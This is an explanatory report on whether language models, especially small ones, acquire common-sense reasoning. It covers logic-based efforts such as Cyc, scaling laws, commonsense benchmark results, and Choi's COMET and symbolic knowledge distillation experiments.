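# Common-Sense Reasoning in Language Models, and Whether Small Models Can Acquire It

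## What common sense is, and how models are built and tested

Suppose someone wants to wash their car at a car wash fifty metres away and asks whether to walk or drive there. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there to be washed, even though most general advice about short distances favours walking. The person asking doesn't mention this requirement, and would probably be puzzled to hear it spelled out.

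Common sense is the everyday knowledge and inference that most people in a community share and expect others to share. *Commonsense knowledge* means the facts themselves, such as that a car must be at the car wash to be washed there. *Commonsense reasoning* means applying such facts to a situation that does not state them. When asked where the car has to be, a person or a program might answer correctly, yet still recommend walking to the car wash to get the car washed. A *hidden constraint* is an unstated condition that a plan must meet to work, such as the car being at the car wash.

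Physical common sense concerns objects and substances, such as knowing that sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot and not in the pin. Social common sense concerns what people want, feel and believe, and includes *social norms*, the shared expectations about what people should or should not do in a situation. Temporal common sense covers order, duration and how long things stay true. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) give the example that if someone owns a house now, they probably owned it two years ago and will probably still own it three years from now. The inference is less certain for times further from the present, and much less certain if the person divorces in between.

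Ordinary inferences mix these kinds. In *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, Choi (2022) discusses a drawing of two monsters in a tunnel, one behind the other. Viewers see an angry monster chasing a frightened one. The two faces are identical, so the anger and fear come from what viewers already know about chases. Choi also doubts that knowledge and reasoning can be cleanly separated. To guess why a man is stacking kindling, people remember what kindling is usually used for, and an inference they make often enough becomes a memory. The distinction is still useful, but a correct answer alone is not enough to tell whether it came from knowledge or reasoning.

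Common sense affects whether a model does what people want, because requests leave much unstated. A guest who asks a robot waiter for wine does not add that the glass should have no cockroach in it. *Intent alignment* means that a model does what its user means, not only what the words literally say. This requires some common sense, but it may require more, since a system could work out what a user means and act otherwise. Communities also differ in what they expect, which *pluralistic alignment* addresses by designing models to serve people with different values, without assuming one correct answer.

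### Why common sense was hard to program

*Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) made the first serious proposal, early in the field's history. It outlined a program called the Advice Taker, which would store everyday facts as sentences of formal logic and deduce from them what to do. In the paper's worked example, a man at his desk at home has to get to the airport. The premises include at(I, desk) and at(desk, home). The relation is transitive (if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z), so the program can deduce at(I, home). After more than twenty steps of this sort, it reaches do(go(desk, car, walking)), which means "walk from your desk to your car."

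The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said McCarthy's paper belonged in "the Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". In *Discussion of the Paper*, his main objection was about relevance. He asked how a machine with millions of facts would pick out the few that serve as premises for a given problem. He also asked why the man in the example should not take a taxi or cancel the flight, and pointed out that the example ignored time. McCarthy answered that he had oversimplified on purpose. He thought the conceptual difficulties already showed up in the small case, and that solving them there would make it easy to add complexity later.

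This proved difficult, partly because everyday rules have exceptions. Standard deductive logic is *monotonic*, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added (if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ {ψ} ⊢ φ). Everyday inference does not work this way. From "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", most people conclude that Tweety flies, then withdraw the conclusion when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. In a monotonic logic, the old conclusion still holds alongside the new one that Tweety does not fly, which is a contradiction. Writing the exception into the rule ("birds that are not penguins fly") does not solve the problem, because there are other exceptions, such as ostriches and birds with broken wings or oil-soaked feathers.

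Logicians responded with *default* rules, which allow a conclusion as long as nothing known counts against it. Such rules would have to cover almost everything. Lenat and Marcus observe that even "each person has an older biological mother" must have an exception, or there would already have been infinitely many people. *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* (Davis, 2017) surveys researchers' long effort to write everyday knowledge down in logic.

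Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, was the largest attempt to write common-sense knowledge down by hand. One of its entries is "You have to be awake to eat". Another is that each half of a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but neither half of a table is a table. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that a person-century of work had produced roughly 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms. The work continued for decades, and an obituary on a research mailing list, PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat*, gives the eventual total as more than 2,000 person-years and 25 million rules. It is hard to judge how much common sense Cyc gained from this work, because three decades into the project nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it.

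Choi argues that logic is a poor medium for common sense because someone has to supply a logical system's concepts and rules in advance, and no one can supply enough of them for ordinary life. Attaching probabilities to the rules deals with exceptions but adds no new concepts. She proposes using natural language instead, because people use it to pass on most of what they know. Lenat had already noticed that writers leave out the assertions Cyc needed, because stating them would confuse or insult the reader. A program that learns from text therefore has to infer common sense mostly from indirect evidence, such as millions of stories in which sleeping people do not eat.

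### How developers build a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next *token*, a token being a word or a piece of one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The program writes by picking a likely token, appending it, and computing again. Everyday knowledge improves these predictions. After "she dropped the glass on the stone floor and it", a model that gives "shattered" a high probability will predict better than one that gives the same probability to "melted".

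The probabilities depend on the model's *parameters*, adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. In *pre-training*, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters, a little at a time, to reduce its prediction error. The error on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the error is 0.69 for a token predicted at 50 per cent and 4.6 for one predicted at 1 per cent.

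A pre-trained model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Developers therefore apply *fine-tuning*, further training on a narrower set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Many also use *learning from human preferences*. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and the developers fit a second model that gives each answer a score r, so that

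P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means a chance of about 88 per cent. The score can then act as the reward in *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The reward can also come from an automatic check instead of from people, which is possible for a sum or a piece of code but seldom for everyday advice. Developers have used such checks to train models that write out a *chain of thought*, intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer.

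*Distillation* trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In *symbolic knowledge distillation*, the teacher writes pieces of knowledge as text, a filter removes the bad ones, and the student learns from the rest. Choi reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, wrote a collection of everyday rules that was larger, higher in quality and more diverse than the human-written one.

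In this report, a *small language model* is one that can run on a consumer device, which at present means roughly under 10 billion parameters, unless a study sets another limit. The limit comes mostly from memory. Ten billion parameters take up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but rounding them to 4 bits each reduces that to 5 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold.

### How researchers test for common sense

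A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. The best-known format for testing common sense goes back to a pair of sentences by computer scientist Terry Winograd. The first is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The second replaces "feared" with "advocated".

In each sentence, the reader has to work out who "they" are. The grammar is the same in both and allows either reading. With "feared", "they" are the councilmen, because officials are responsible for public order and their fear of violence would explain a refusal. With "advocated", "they" are the demonstrators, because officials turn away applicants who call for violence. Only the verb differs, so the reader has to choose using knowledge of what councils do, which is not in the text.

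Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, turned this into a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in 2012. Each item has two noun phrases of the same type, a pronoun that could refer to either, and a special word whose replacement switches the answer. Pairing the two versions guards against programs that ignore the special word, since they will answer both versions alike and get exactly one right, which is no better than chance. Good items are hard to write. "The women stopped taking pills because they were pregnant" fails as a schema because pills cannot be pregnant, so the pronoun can be resolved without reasoning about the situation.

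Levesque's challenge was small, and language models had largely beaten it by 2019. Larger benchmarks appeared around the same time:

- **WinoGrande** contains about 44,000 problems modelled on Winograd's, with a blank in place of the pronoun and two names or nouns to choose from. If Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, which of them had less time to get ready for school?
- **HellaSwag** gives the start of an everyday scene or a set of instructions and asks which of four continuations comes next. A model wrote the wrong continuations, and the designers kept the ones that other models found hard to reject.
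- **PIQA** states a practical goal, such as separating an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle, and offers two methods, only one of which would work.
- **CommonsenseQA** asks short general questions with five possible answers. Question writers started from related concepts in an existing knowledge base, so that several answers have some association with the question.
- **Social IQa** describes a small social situation and asks about someone's motives, feelings or next step, with three answers to choose from. Alex has spilled dinner all over the floor: what will Alex want to do now?

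A tester can score a model on these tests without having it write anything. The tester can append each candidate answer to the question, have the model compute the probability of the answer's tokens, and count the most probable candidate as the model's choice. For a Winograd schema, the tester replaces the pronoun with each noun phrase in turn and compares the probabilities of the two whole sentences.

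The scoring method can change which answer wins. Suppose one answer has two tokens, each with probability 0.3, and another has five, each with probability 0.6. The products are 0.09 and about 0.078, so the short answer wins. If testers average the log-probability per token instead, the long one wins. With chat models, testers often skip this calculation and ask for the letter of the chosen option. In all these methods, the model only has to choose among answers that someone else thought of. Choi objects that people do not reason this way, since someone looking at the monsters in the tunnel immediately infers a chase and never considers whether the monsters are standing on one foot.

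### Four views

Researchers and developers disagree about how much common sense all this training gives models of different sizes. Some think models acquire it through more parameters, more text and more training, without anyone teaching it separately. Others think people can teach it to small models. Choi (2023), in *Common Sense*, argued that small models can beat much larger ones if they get the right knowledge and better reasoning algorithms. A more practical view is that most of the work people give to models is narrow and repetitive, so a small model trained for the job is enough, even if it does poorly at other tasks. Sceptics, including Davis and Marcus in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, grant that models may hold many everyday facts but deny that they reason with them reliably.

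## The view that scale brings common sense

According to the scaling view, a large enough model trained on enough text should pick up everyday facts, including many that nobody would think to write down, because they help it predict the next word. This implies that writing such facts down by hand, as Cyc's engineers did for decades, was the wrong kind of work.

The general argument also applies outside language. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that methods which exploit computation eventually far outperform those that rely on human knowledge. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 used massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built around knowledge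 of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton thinks building in knowledge always helps in the short term, but the gains eventually level off, while computation keeps getting cheaper. He wants researchers to stop building in simple ways of thinking about space, objects and multiple agents, among other things, because the world is endlessly complex. He would build in only general methods for discovering that complexity.

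Those three topics cover a good deal of common sense. But success is easy to check in most of Sutton's cases, such as whether a program won a game or transcribed a word correctly. Everyday advice can't be scored this way, so the history of chess is weaker evidence here.

The link to language is that everyday knowledge improves next-word prediction, as with the glass dropped on a stone floor. Spelling, grammar and stock phrases get a model a long way, but some words depend on the situation that the text describes, and a model that keeps track of the situation makes smaller errors on them. Nobody has to label the sentence about the glass as a lesson about breakage. (A plain association between glass, dropping and shattering would also work here, which is where sceptics start.)

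A test called LAMBADA measures something close to common sense. The model has to supply the last word of a passage, which can't be guessed from the final sentence alone. By early 2020 progress had slowed. A doubling of model size had added only 1.5 points, and some researchers concluded that making models orders of magnitude larger was not the way forward. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) then introduced GPT-3, which had ten times the parameters of any earlier model of its kind. It scored 76 per cent, 8 points above the previous best, and 86 per cent when the prompt included some solved examples. A significant minority of LAMBADA seems to have been in GPT-3's training text, although the team's own analysis found that this made little difference.

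### How prediction error falls with scale

A *scaling law* is a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts a model's error, or *loss*, from its size and the amount of text it trains on. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large both became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the data. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the text grows.

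This example uses E = 1.7, A = B = 400, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which are round numbers close to those researchers have fitted to real models.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 300 billion | 2.29 |
| 10 billion | 300 billion | 2.10 |
| 100 billion | 300 billion | 2.02 |
| 10 billion | 3 trillion | 1.99 |

The first tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by 0.19 and the second by only 0.09. These seemingly small gains, from a loss of 2.29 to 2.02, raise the typical probability the model gives to the right token from about 10 per cent to about 13 per cent. On the scaling view, much of what is left to learn at this stage is knowledge about the world.

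Brown and colleagues tested whether the pattern would continue by training eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. Loss kept falling as a power of the computation used, with only small deviations, over a range extending a hundred times beyond earlier measurements. They argued that the models were not just getting better at spurious details of their training text, because lower loss went with better scores on a wide range of tasks. On TriviaQA, where the models answered factual questions from memory, accuracy rose smoothly with size. A scaling law only predicts loss, so the claim that scale brings common sense has to rest on task scores like these.

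### Scores since GPT-2

GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. DeepMind later trained a slightly smaller model, with 1.4 billion, whose results roughly indicate what a model of that size could do. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that, with no solved examples in the prompt, this model scored 57 per cent on HellaSwag, 58 on WinoGrande and 74 on PIQA. Guessing would give 25, 50 and 50. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, scored 79, 71 and 81.

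Then size alone seemed to stop helping on HellaSwag. GPT-3 scored 78.9 per cent with 175 billion parameters, Gopher 79.1 with 280 billion, and a third model 80.2 with 530 billion. Tripling the parameter count had added about one point, while people scored 95.6. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3 per cent on HellaSwag and 87.5 on WinoGrande. Both GPT-4 scores were obtained with solved examples in the prompt, but such examples had raised GPT-3's HellaSwag score by less than a point. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, data or training method, so outsiders can't tell how much of the jump came from scale.

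After that, HellaSwag could no longer distinguish between the best models, and developers turned to other tests. The 2020 GPT-3 paper had a subsection devoted to HellaSwag. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it led with results on research mathematics, unfamiliar puzzle games and software exploits.

SimpleBench is a harder test of everyday reasoning. One of its published questions gives the number of ice cubes dropped each minute into a pan where an egg is frying, and the model must work out how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is zero because ice melts in a hot pan, although the question looks like an arithmetic problem. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the test has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs. Guessing would score about 17 per cent.

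OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 17.8 per cent, about the same as guessing, and GPT-4o mini scored 10.7, which suggests that it favoured the wrong answers. By late 2025 the leader was Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 76.4 per cent, still below the human average of 83.7. The latest figures come from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026). Tabbit, a browser company, copied the leaderboard on 8 September and says it could not recheck the source. Its page lists 86.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 86.5 for GPT-6 Astra Pro and 83.6 for GPT-6 Astra. Its figure of 81.9 for the earlier Claude Fable 5 matches the one in a newsletter by Doroshenko, which makes the copy somewhat more credible.

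If those scores are right, models went from guessing to roughly human accuracy on this test in about two years. The scores don't show that models have passed people, because the human average comes from nine volunteers who answered 25 questions each. With only about 225 answers, chance alone could move that average by five points either way.

Models do much worse when the everyday cues are in pictures. According to a Russian news report, *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian tested 25 models on 522 questions about images and video clips, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones or who in a room has unspoken authority. People got 93.1 per cent right, while GPT-6 Astra, the best model, got 53.6 per cent. The testers attributed 94 per cent of the errors to missed visual details and only 5 per cent to faulty reasoning, so someone who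 holds the scaling view can blame poor visual perception. Still, knowing which details in a room matter is arguably part of common sense, and giving the models more computation for reasoning did not help.

Consistency is another weak point. In November 2026 Google released Humanity's First Exam, a test of 544 elementary prompts that checks whether models solve simple tasks and slight variations of them every time. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the previous six months but gives no scores. A model that is right four times out of five does well on an average like SimpleBench's, but someone relying on it for everyday advice would notice the errors.

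### A controlled study of size

The models in the history above differ in many ways at once. Hoffmann and colleagues compared six that differ mainly in size, from 44 million parameters to Gopher's 280 billion. DeepMind trained all six on the same collection of text, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the tests.

They also added a control, the *answer-only baseline*. In one Social IQa question, Tracy takes Jesse's students on a field trip and pays for everyone, and the model must choose how to describe Tracy. In the answer-only version, the model scores "very generous" and the other options without seeing the story. If the test depended entirely on the story, the model would do no better than chance.

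Gopher scored far above chance on two of the four tests without seeing the question. It got 57 per cent on HellaSwag, where chance is 25, and 73 per cent on PIQA, where chance is 50. Larger models also did better than smaller ones without the question, so part of the rise in scores with size does not depend on the question. The last three columns below show how many points each model gained from seeing the question.

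| Test | Gopher, answer only | Gopher, with question | Gain at 44 million | Gain at 7 billion | Gain at 280 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.0 | 79.1 | 2.2 | 19.1 | 22.1 |
| WinoGrande | 50.8 | 71.1 | 2.8 | 12.2 | 20.3 |
| Social IQa | 36.3 | 50.2 | 6.5 | 11.2 | 13.9 |
| PIQA | 73.2 | 80.5 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 7.3 |

WinoGrande is the best evidence for the scaling view. The answer-only score stays near chance at every size, while the gain from seeing the whole sentence grows from 3 points to 20. But on PIQA, the gain is the same at 7 billion parameters as at 280 billion, so the answer-only score improves as much as the full score over that range.

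Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the answer-only scores to surface cues, meaning quirks of wording that give the right answer away. That may not fully explain the scores on PIQA, which asks about practical methods. Some methods are bad whatever the goal, so a model that rejects them without seeing the goal may be using knowledge about objects. The answer-only baseline can't show whether a model used this knowledge or surface cues.

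The researchers also estimated that, if scores kept rising with size at the same rate, a model would need at least 1.4 trillion parameters to match people on HellaSwag and more than 100 trillion on the other three tests. They concluded that larger models alone were unlikely to match people soon, and suggested teaching models common sense explicitly or training them on images as well as text.

How the models were prompted and scored mattered about as much as their size. On HellaSwag, the 7-billion-parameter model's score varied by nearly 20 points between the worst and best choices of prompt format and scoring rule, while going from 1.4 to 7 billion parameters added 13 points. This makes small differences between scores from different papers hard to interpret, but it doesn't undermine the comparison within the study, which treated every size the same way.

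### Does a model have to be large?

Both the GPT-3 experiments and the Gopher study show that a larger model does better than a smaller one trained on the same text. But other things usually grow along with size, and some of them can substitute for it, so a model may not need to be large to have common sense.

The move from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is the standard example of what size can do, but *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a discussion among researchers, notes that the training text also grew, from 40 gigabytes to 570. In the worked example earlier, the 10-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens ends up with a slightly lower loss than the 100-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion. Both runs use about the same amount of computation, which is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Sutton's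 argument is about computation, so it is consistent with using more of it on either a larger model or more data.

GPT-3 was an extreme case, trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Developers have since trained small models for much longer. In 2023 the French company Mistral released a model with 7 billion parameters and reported scores of about 81 per cent on HellaSwag, 75 on WinoGrande and 83 on PIQA. The model is one-fortieth the size of Gopher but scored higher on all three tests, and it scored 6 to 12 points above DeepMind's own 7-billion-parameter model. Mistral did not say how much text it used, and that text may have included test questions, so the comparison is imperfect. Even so, the results make it doubtful that a model had to be as large as Gopher to match its scores.

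Training after the main run matters too. DeepSeek's R1 has the same number of parameters as its V3, but DeepSeek trained R1 further, with reinforcement learning, to reason at length before answering. On SimpleBench, V3 scored 18.9 per cent and R1 scored 30.9. The test's standard prompt already tells models to think step by step, so R1's advantage does not come simply from being told to reason. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 scored 26.3, and its "Thinking" version scored 39.6. As a rough comparison with the effect of size, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 19.9 and its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 23.0. The smaller model is also newer, which probably narrows that gap.

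*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) compared models' judgements with people's. Developers build their models differently enough that the study had to control for each model's family before estimating the effect of size.

None of this shows that a model small enough for a laptop can match the leaders on hard questions. The smallest model with a published size on the late-2025 leaderboard had 70 billion parameters. People who hold the scaling view can also fairly reply that many of the small models that do well learned partly from text that larger models generated, so somebody had to build the larger models first.

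## The view that common sense can be taught to small models

Yejin Choi, a computer scientist now at Stanford, agrees that larger models know more about everyday life than smaller ones, but disputes the scaling view that size is the only way to get that knowledge. She argues that large models still make strange mistakes partly because people seldom write down the knowledge that would prevent them. In her view, a much smaller model should be able to compete if researchers supply this knowledge directly and improve the training examples and the methods the model uses to work out its answers.

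### Strange mistakes

In her 2023 TED talk, *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid*, Choi described three questions she had asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The first was how long thirty pieces of clothing would take to dry in the sun if five took five hours, and GPT-4 answered 30 hours. The second was how to measure six litres with a six-litre jug and a twelve-litre jug. GPT-4 gave four steps of filling and pouring, although filling the smaller jug once would do. The third was whether cycling over a bridge suspended above nails and broken glass would cause a flat tyre, and GPT-4 answered that it very likely would.

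Choi kept testing GPT-4 on versions of the clothes question, all of which can be answered by anyone who knows that clothes dry side by side. Davis's *Whack-A-Mole* tells the story in verse. By June, GPT-4 answered the original question correctly. Choi then asked how long twenty items would take to dry if five took ten hours, and GPT-4 answered 40 hours. Two months later it got that version right too. In her third version, a shirt took three hours to dry and a pair of trousers took five, and she asked how long two shirts would take. GPT-4 answered six hours.

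Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI trained GPT-4 on these questions or improved it more generally. In the talk, Choi had already objected to fixing such errors by adding similar examples to the training data, because people can answer these questions correctly without practising on similar ones.

A few questions can't show how common these errors were. Models newer than GPT-4 do far better on SimpleBench, which contains many questions of this kind, so the clothes example is mainly evidence of what scaling had not solved by 2023.

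### Why web text might not be enough

Like Lenat, Choi thinks people don't write down the missing knowledge because it is too obvious. She compares it to dark matter, which nobody can see but affects the motion of everything else. Unspoken rules about objects and people similarly affect how writers use words and how readers understand them. In a 2024 interview for Quanta Magazine's *Will AI Ever Have Common Sense?*, she said that many web pages mention that apples are edible and usually red or green, and models have learned this, but hardly anyone explains that thirty shirts dry as fast as five.

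Proponents of scaling answer that indirect evidence adds up over trillions of words. Choi partly agrees, and told Quanta Magazine that GPT-4 had acquired an impressive amount of common sense, more than she had seen in any earlier system. But she argues that models pick up this knowledge as a by-product of predicting words, which leaves it patchy and makes learning inefficient. Children learn from far less text. They also constantly ask "why", and adults answer with statements they would never bother to make to each other. Choi's group tried to imitate this by writing down large numbers of such statements and training models on them.

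Companies already do something similar when they fine-tune models and collect human preferences, which Choi likens to commissioning textbooks and hiring tutors. But they keep most of this material secret. She wants it to be public so that others can inspect it, correct it and add the norms of their own communities.

The other part of her proposal is a better procedure for getting answers out of an existing model. Choi's example is DeLorean, a method for filling in the middle of a story when the beginning and end are known. A language model writes from left to right, so it normally can't take the ending into account. DeLorean has the model draft a middle, measures how well the ending follows from it, and adjusts the model's internal representation of the draft to make the ending more likely. It repeats this several times without changing the model's parameters.

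Choi's arguments allow for some scale. After the TED talk, she said there might be a right amount of it, beyond which something else would matter more.

She also wants small models for reasons other than their performance. In Stanford HAI's *Yejin Choi* (2025), she called current models excessively large and expensive, and noted that only a few technology companies can build them. In January 2026, on The TWIML AI Podcast's *The Evolution of Reasoning in Small Language Models with Yejin Choi* (2026), she said she wants people who can't buy many GPUs (the chips used for training), such as academics, to be able to create, adapt and run language models too. She thinks small models have been neglected because investors and developers follow each other towards whatever has already worked. In her view, spending even a fraction of the money now spent on scale on small models might show that they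 can do much more. She points out that computers and phones started out large and then shrank, and that the human brain runs on less power than a light bulb.

These are good reasons to try, but they aren't evidence that small models can succeed. Choi's side draws its evidence from a series of experiments that began in 2019.

### ATOMIC and COMET

ATOMIC is a collection of everyday inferences that paid contributors wrote online. Each entry is a *triple* of an event, a relation and an inference. For example, if the event is "X goes to the store", the inference for the relation "what X needed beforehand" is that X needs to drive there, and the inference for "the effect on X" is that X gets food. Events and inferences are ordinary phrases, so contributors didn't need to learn a logical language, as Cyc's engineers did.

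The first version, from 2019, had 877,000 triples and nine relations, all about people. In *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) enlarged it to 1.33 million triples and 23 relations, adding physical objects and sequences of events. These are some of its entries:

| Event or object | Relation | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| X runs out of steam | X then wants | to get some energy |
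| X runs out of steam | other people see X as | lazy |
| X runs out of steam | what might prevent this | drinks too much coffee |
| bread | possible use | make French toast |

Even 1.33 million entries cover very little of daily life, so a program that could only look things up would usually find nothing. COMET, which Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *COMET*, is a language model that writes the missing inference instead. They started with OpenAI's first GPT model, which had about 117 million parameters and had already learned from books. They then fine-tuned it on ATOMIC. Each training example is a triple written as one sequence, such as "X goes to the mall", then a special token for X's intention, then "to buy clothes". The model sees everything up to the relation and has to predict the rest. Its error is

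L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs only over the tokens of the inference. This is the same error as in pre-training, so COMET is still a next-word predictor. What changes is that every word it has to predict now belongs to a piece of common sense.

The researchers tested COMET on events that were not in its training data. When it gave one answer to each prompt, raters judged 77.5 per cent of its inferences plausible, compared with 86.2 per cent of those written by people. When it had to give ten, they accepted 56 per cent. A version without pre-training scored 50 per cent on the same ten-answer test, so COMET got most of what it needed from the triples, but pre-training on ordinary text also helped.

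Choi illustrates this with an example that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, had used to show their limits. In the example, someone named Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches. ATOMIC has no entry about stacking kindling, but COMET inferred that Gary wants to start a fire. It also inferred that he first needed to get a lighter, which is less convincing given that he has matches.

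### COMET against GPT-3

Hwang and colleagues then built two versions of COMET, one from GPT-2 XL and another from BART, a smaller model that processes the whole prompt in both directions before generating text. They compared both with GPT-3 on 5,000 prompts from the larger ATOMIC. Again, none of the events or objects in the test appeared in COMET's training triples. GPT-3's prompt included a few solved examples.

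| Model | Parameters | Trained on ATOMIC | Inferences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | no | 36.6% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | no | 73.0% |
| COMET (GPT-2 XL) | 1.5 billion | yes | 72.5% |
| COMET (BART) | 0.4 billion | yes | 84.5% |

COMET, with fewer than half a billion parameters, beat GPT-3, a model more than 400 times its size, by about 12 points. The comparison is uneven because COMET was trained extensively on this exact kind of question, while GPT-3 was given only a few examples. But training on ATOMIC also doubled GPT-2 XL's score, and that gain doesn't depend on the comparison with GPT-3.

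The experiment also gives some support to the claim about unwritten knowledge. When the models were prompted for things that might prevent an event, raters accepted only 1.3 per cent of the untrained GPT-2 XL's answers, but 85 per cent of those from the BART version of COMET. People don't often write down such obstacles, for example that an allergy might stop someone adopting a cat. But GPT-2 XL may have scored low partly because it had no examples of the sort of answer the prompt called for.

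Hwang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their main result. COMET had never seen a triple about the events in the test, so any knowledge it had of them must have come from pre-training. The triples may have taught it more about how to express knowledge it already had than about the world. If so, training on such triples can only bring out what a small model has already learned from ordinary text.

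The training data has to be accurate. Hwang and colleagues also trained models on TransOMCS, a collection of 18 million triples that a program had extracted from web text. Raters accepted only 42 per cent of those triples. These models did slightly worse than GPT-2 XL did without any extra training.

### Symbolic knowledge distillation, step by step

Writing ATOMIC by hand was slow and expensive. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write a new version and used people only to check samples of it. The new version covered seven relations, all about the causes and effects of events involving people.

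They first used GPT-3 to generate events. Each prompt listed ten numbered events, drawn at random from 100 good ones in ATOMIC, and ended with the number 11, after which GPT-3 wrote another event. Repeating this produced 165,000 different events, such as "X learns to type fast", compared with about 6,000 in the matching part of ATOMIC.

The researchers then generated inferences about each event. To find out what an event requires, they gave GPT-3 ten solved examples, such as "X goes jogging" followed by "For this to happen, X needed to wear running shoes", then the new event and the opening words "For this to happen, X needed". For the typing event, GPT-3 wrote "to have taken typing lessons", which completed the triple. The researchers requested ten inferences for each event and relation, nearly 12 million in all. They used Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, because the largest would have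 cost too much. Removing duplicates and fragments left 6.46 million triples.

Some of these were wrong. In one, X cannot find his shirt and, as a result, is wearing a shirt. To catch such cases, people labelled a random sample of 10,000 triples as acceptable or not, and the researchers trained a classifier, the *critic*, to predict their labels. The critic has to consider the event and the inference together, since nothing is wrong with either half of the shirt triple alone. In a formula, the filtered teacher is

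P(x) ∝ P_GPT-3(x | prompt) × A(x),

where A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts the triple x and 0 if it doesn't. A triple the critic accepts keeps its share of the probability, and a rejected one drops out. If the critic accepts the typing triple, it goes into the training data. If it rejects the shirt triple, the student never sees it.

The student, GPT-2 XL, learned to produce "to have taken typing lessons" when given the event and the relation, just as COMET learned from triples that people had written. In classic distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. Training on samples from the teacher approximates this, since the average of −log P_student(x) over those samples estimates the cross-entropy between the two models. Training on samples also works when a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, as with GPT-3.

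Raters then judged samples from each dataset. The critic can be more or less strict, so there are several filtered versions, two of which appear here.

| Dataset | Triples | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people (same seven relations) | 0.6 million | 86.8% |
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% |
| GPT-3, lightly filtered | 5.1 million | 88.4% |
| GPT-3, strictly filtered | 2.5 million | 96.4% |

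The students answered a separate set of 1,000 prompts based on events from the human-written collection.

| Model | Inferences accepted |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no extra training | 45.1% |
| GPT-3 | 73.3% |
| Student, unfiltered GPT-3 triples | 78.4% |
| Student, human-written triples | 81.5% |
| Student, strictly filtered GPT-3 triples | 87.5% |

The best student learned from 2.5 million triples and scored 9 points higher than the one that learned from all 6.5 million, so accuracy again mattered more than quantity. West and colleagues also estimate that the whole machine-written collection cost about $6,000, compared with $40,000 for the much smaller human-written one.

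Even the student that learned from unfiltered triples beat its teacher. The researchers suggest that training may have smoothed out some of GPT-3's mistakes, and that specialising in one kind of task may help. They didn't compare the students with GPT-3 plus the critic, which would have been a stronger baseline. They say that GPT-3 answered the test prompts by the same method that had produced the dataset. This suggests that the students beat Curie. If so, the paper is wrong to claim that the student was a hundred times smaller than the model it beat.

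The machine-written collection has more different triples than the human one, and Choi has called it more diverse, but it is also more repetitive. About 93 per cent of the human-written triples were clearly different from each other, compared with 68 per cent of GPT-3's. For one relation, how X feels afterwards, GPT-3 produced over a million triples with only about 2,000 different feelings, while people used 12,000 in 62,000 triples. Across all relations, strict filtering raised GPT-3's share of clearly different triples to 80 per cent, perhaps because its mistakes tended to follow the same few patterns.

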